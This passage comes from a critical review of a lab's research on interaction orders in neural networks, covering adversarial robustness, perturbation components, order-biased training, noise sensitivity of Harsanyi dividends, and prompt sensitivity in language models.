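Random dropping corrects far more adversarial examples on standard networks. But the group filled each dropped pixel with the average of its neighbours, which smooths the image and could erase the perturbation without specifically affecting high-order interactions. The attacks also stopped as soon as they succeeded, so the adversarial examples were close to the decision boundary and easy to reverse. And the experiment applies both kinds of masking to networks that are already trained, so it doesn't test what cutout does during training.

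The derivation is also less selective than the lab suggests. Dropping 30% of the players eliminates interactions above order 0.7n. But by the paper's formula, it also removes 30% of the contribution at order 0 and about 60% at order 0.5n, although the lab describes the effect on low orders as slight.

### Components of a perturbation

*Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* again uses the game in which the players are parts of the perturbation. In one experiment, the group measured how much each region of an image helps to keep the perturbation small. They compared an attack that limits the $L_2$ norm with one that limits the largest change to any pixel. The two attacks distributed their changes differently but depended on similar regions. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, their maps of regional importance scored 0.68 to 0.76, and their maps of the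 size of the changes scored 0.47 to 0.67. Each average comes from only ten samples.

In another experiment, the group joined neighbouring pixels that interact strongly into components. These often cut across recognisable objects. One, for example, covered a girl's neck, hair and unrelated areas. On the Pascal VOC photographs, 55.6% of components lay mainly in the foreground for a standard ResNet-18, against 90.4% for an adversarially trained one. The share that mainly lowered the true class's score, rather than raising the target class's, was 34.9% for the standard network and 55.3% for the adversarially trained one.

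ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 changed in the same direction on these photographs and on a set of bird images. Attacks on robust networks therefore seem to concentrate more on the object, which fits the older view that such networks attend to the foreground. However, the method joins only neighbours, so it could not have found a component made of distant parts.

### Training networks to use particular orders

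The lab later changed interactions directly, which tests cause better than comparing trained networks. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, found that ordinary networks have strong low- and high-order interactions and weak middle-order ones. They added training losses that encourage or suppress interactions of chosen orders. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, extended the robustness test to networks biased towards low and middle orders. The table gives percentage accuracy under PGD attack for five- and eight-layer networks.

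| Orders favoured | Census, 5 layers | Census, 8 layers | TV commercials, 5 layers | TV commercials, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 42.40 | 44.65 | 29.76 | 28.86 |
| None (normal training) | 38.22 | 39.33 | 27.01 | 25.92 |
| Middle | 15.93 | 18.10 | 23.70 | 22.55 |
| High | 7.31 | 2.02 | 22.00 | 20.58 |

This is the lab's best evidence that order affects robustness. Networks trained to use high orders were the easiest to attack in all four settings, and the difference was very large on the census data. The group says that all four kinds of network had similar accuracy without an attack, so poorer classification overall does not explain the vulnerability.

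In the middle row, shifting normal networks towards middle-order interactions cut accuracy under attack on the census data by more than half. Normal networks use high orders more than middle ones, so this shift should have helped if high-order interactions were the main weakness. The results fit better with the idea that low-order interactions protect a network than with the idea that high-order ones are uniquely dangerous. The extra loss terms may also reduce robustness in ways unrelated to order.

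These are small networks trained on tabular data with 12 and 10 inputs. The group also trained image classifiers with the same losses but did not report their accuracy under attack. The high-order figures are identical in the two papers, although the papers describe different combinations of losses.

### Interactions among larger groups

Much of the lab's later work uses another measure, the Harsanyi dividend. It assigns an effect to a whole group $S$ after removing the effects of all smaller groups inside it:

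$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

In the three-player game, the dividend of all three players together is 1.5, which is the reward of 6 minus 2.5 for the single players and 2 for the pair of players 1 and 2. "Order" now means the size of the group, not the number of other players present.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts*, studied how random noise affects these dividends. Keeping only the simplest term of a Taylor expansion, they proved that the variance of a dividend under noise is

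$$U_S^2\left[\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\right)^{|S|}-1\right]$$

where $U_S$ is the dividend's size without noise, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\tau$ is how far masking moves each input. If $\sigma/\tau$ is 0.1, the variance relative to $U_S^2$ is 0.01 for one input, 0.10 for ten and 1.70 for a hundred. Sensitivity thus grows almost in proportion to group size at first and exponentially only for large groups. The proof applies to random noise. An attacker chooses a direction that does damage, so the result doesn't determine which orders an attack will disturb most.

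Part of the sensitivity comes from the measure itself. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) reports that small noise in a network's output can strongly affect the extracted interactions, especially high-order ones. The dividend of a ten-player group adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so if each has independent noise, the noise in the result is 32 times larger than in a single output. To reduce this effect, the lab learns a small noise term and removes it before computing the interactions. The pairwise interaction in the NeurIPS paper avoids this problem because it combines only four outputs at every order.

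*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports related tests of 50 language models at Tongji University, where one of the lab's regular co-authors works. The researchers measured AND interactions, which need every word in a group to be present, and OR interactions, which need only one. They made harmless changes to the prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". High-order interactions changed most, as in the lab's image experiments.

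Larger and fine-tuned models were less sensitive, mainly because their low-order interactions became more stable. Ren and colleagues had reported that adversarial training made high-order interactions more robust, so the two kinds of improvement work differently. Even when a model's answer stayed the same, 60 to 80% of its important interactions were unstable. Large changes in interactions can evidently cancel out, so finding them doesn't by itself explain a wrong answer.

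### Masking and the meaning of the scores

All these measurements depend on how a network responds to masked inputs. An image with most of its cells replaced by an average colour looks very different from a training photograph, and the network may respond to the replacement colour as well as to the remaining cells. This is a particular concern at low orders, where almost everything is masked. If the network cannot recognise the object in the masked image with or without the attack, the attack will appear to leave low-order interactions intact even if it would disrupt small features in a complete image.

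To check whether the choice of mask mattered, Ren and colleagues repeated the ResNet-18 measurement with zeros instead of average values. Attacks still mainly affected high orders. The result is therefore not specific to one fill colour, but both versions leave the image nearly blank at low orders. The lab has also developed a way to learn suitable replacement values, and the Bayesian paper moves each input a fixed distance towards its average. Filling the gaps with realistic image content would be a stronger check.

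A separate dispute is whether interactions describe how a network reasons. The lab calls them faithful because their sum reproduces the output on every masked version of an input, but this is true for any function, as is the pairwise identity. The lab's better argument is that only a few interactions have much effect on the output. Qin and colleagues found that the strongest 3 to 5% of interactions nearly reproduced a language model's outputs on all masked inputs. These interactions compactly summarize how the model responds to masking, but the model could produce the same responses through a different computation.
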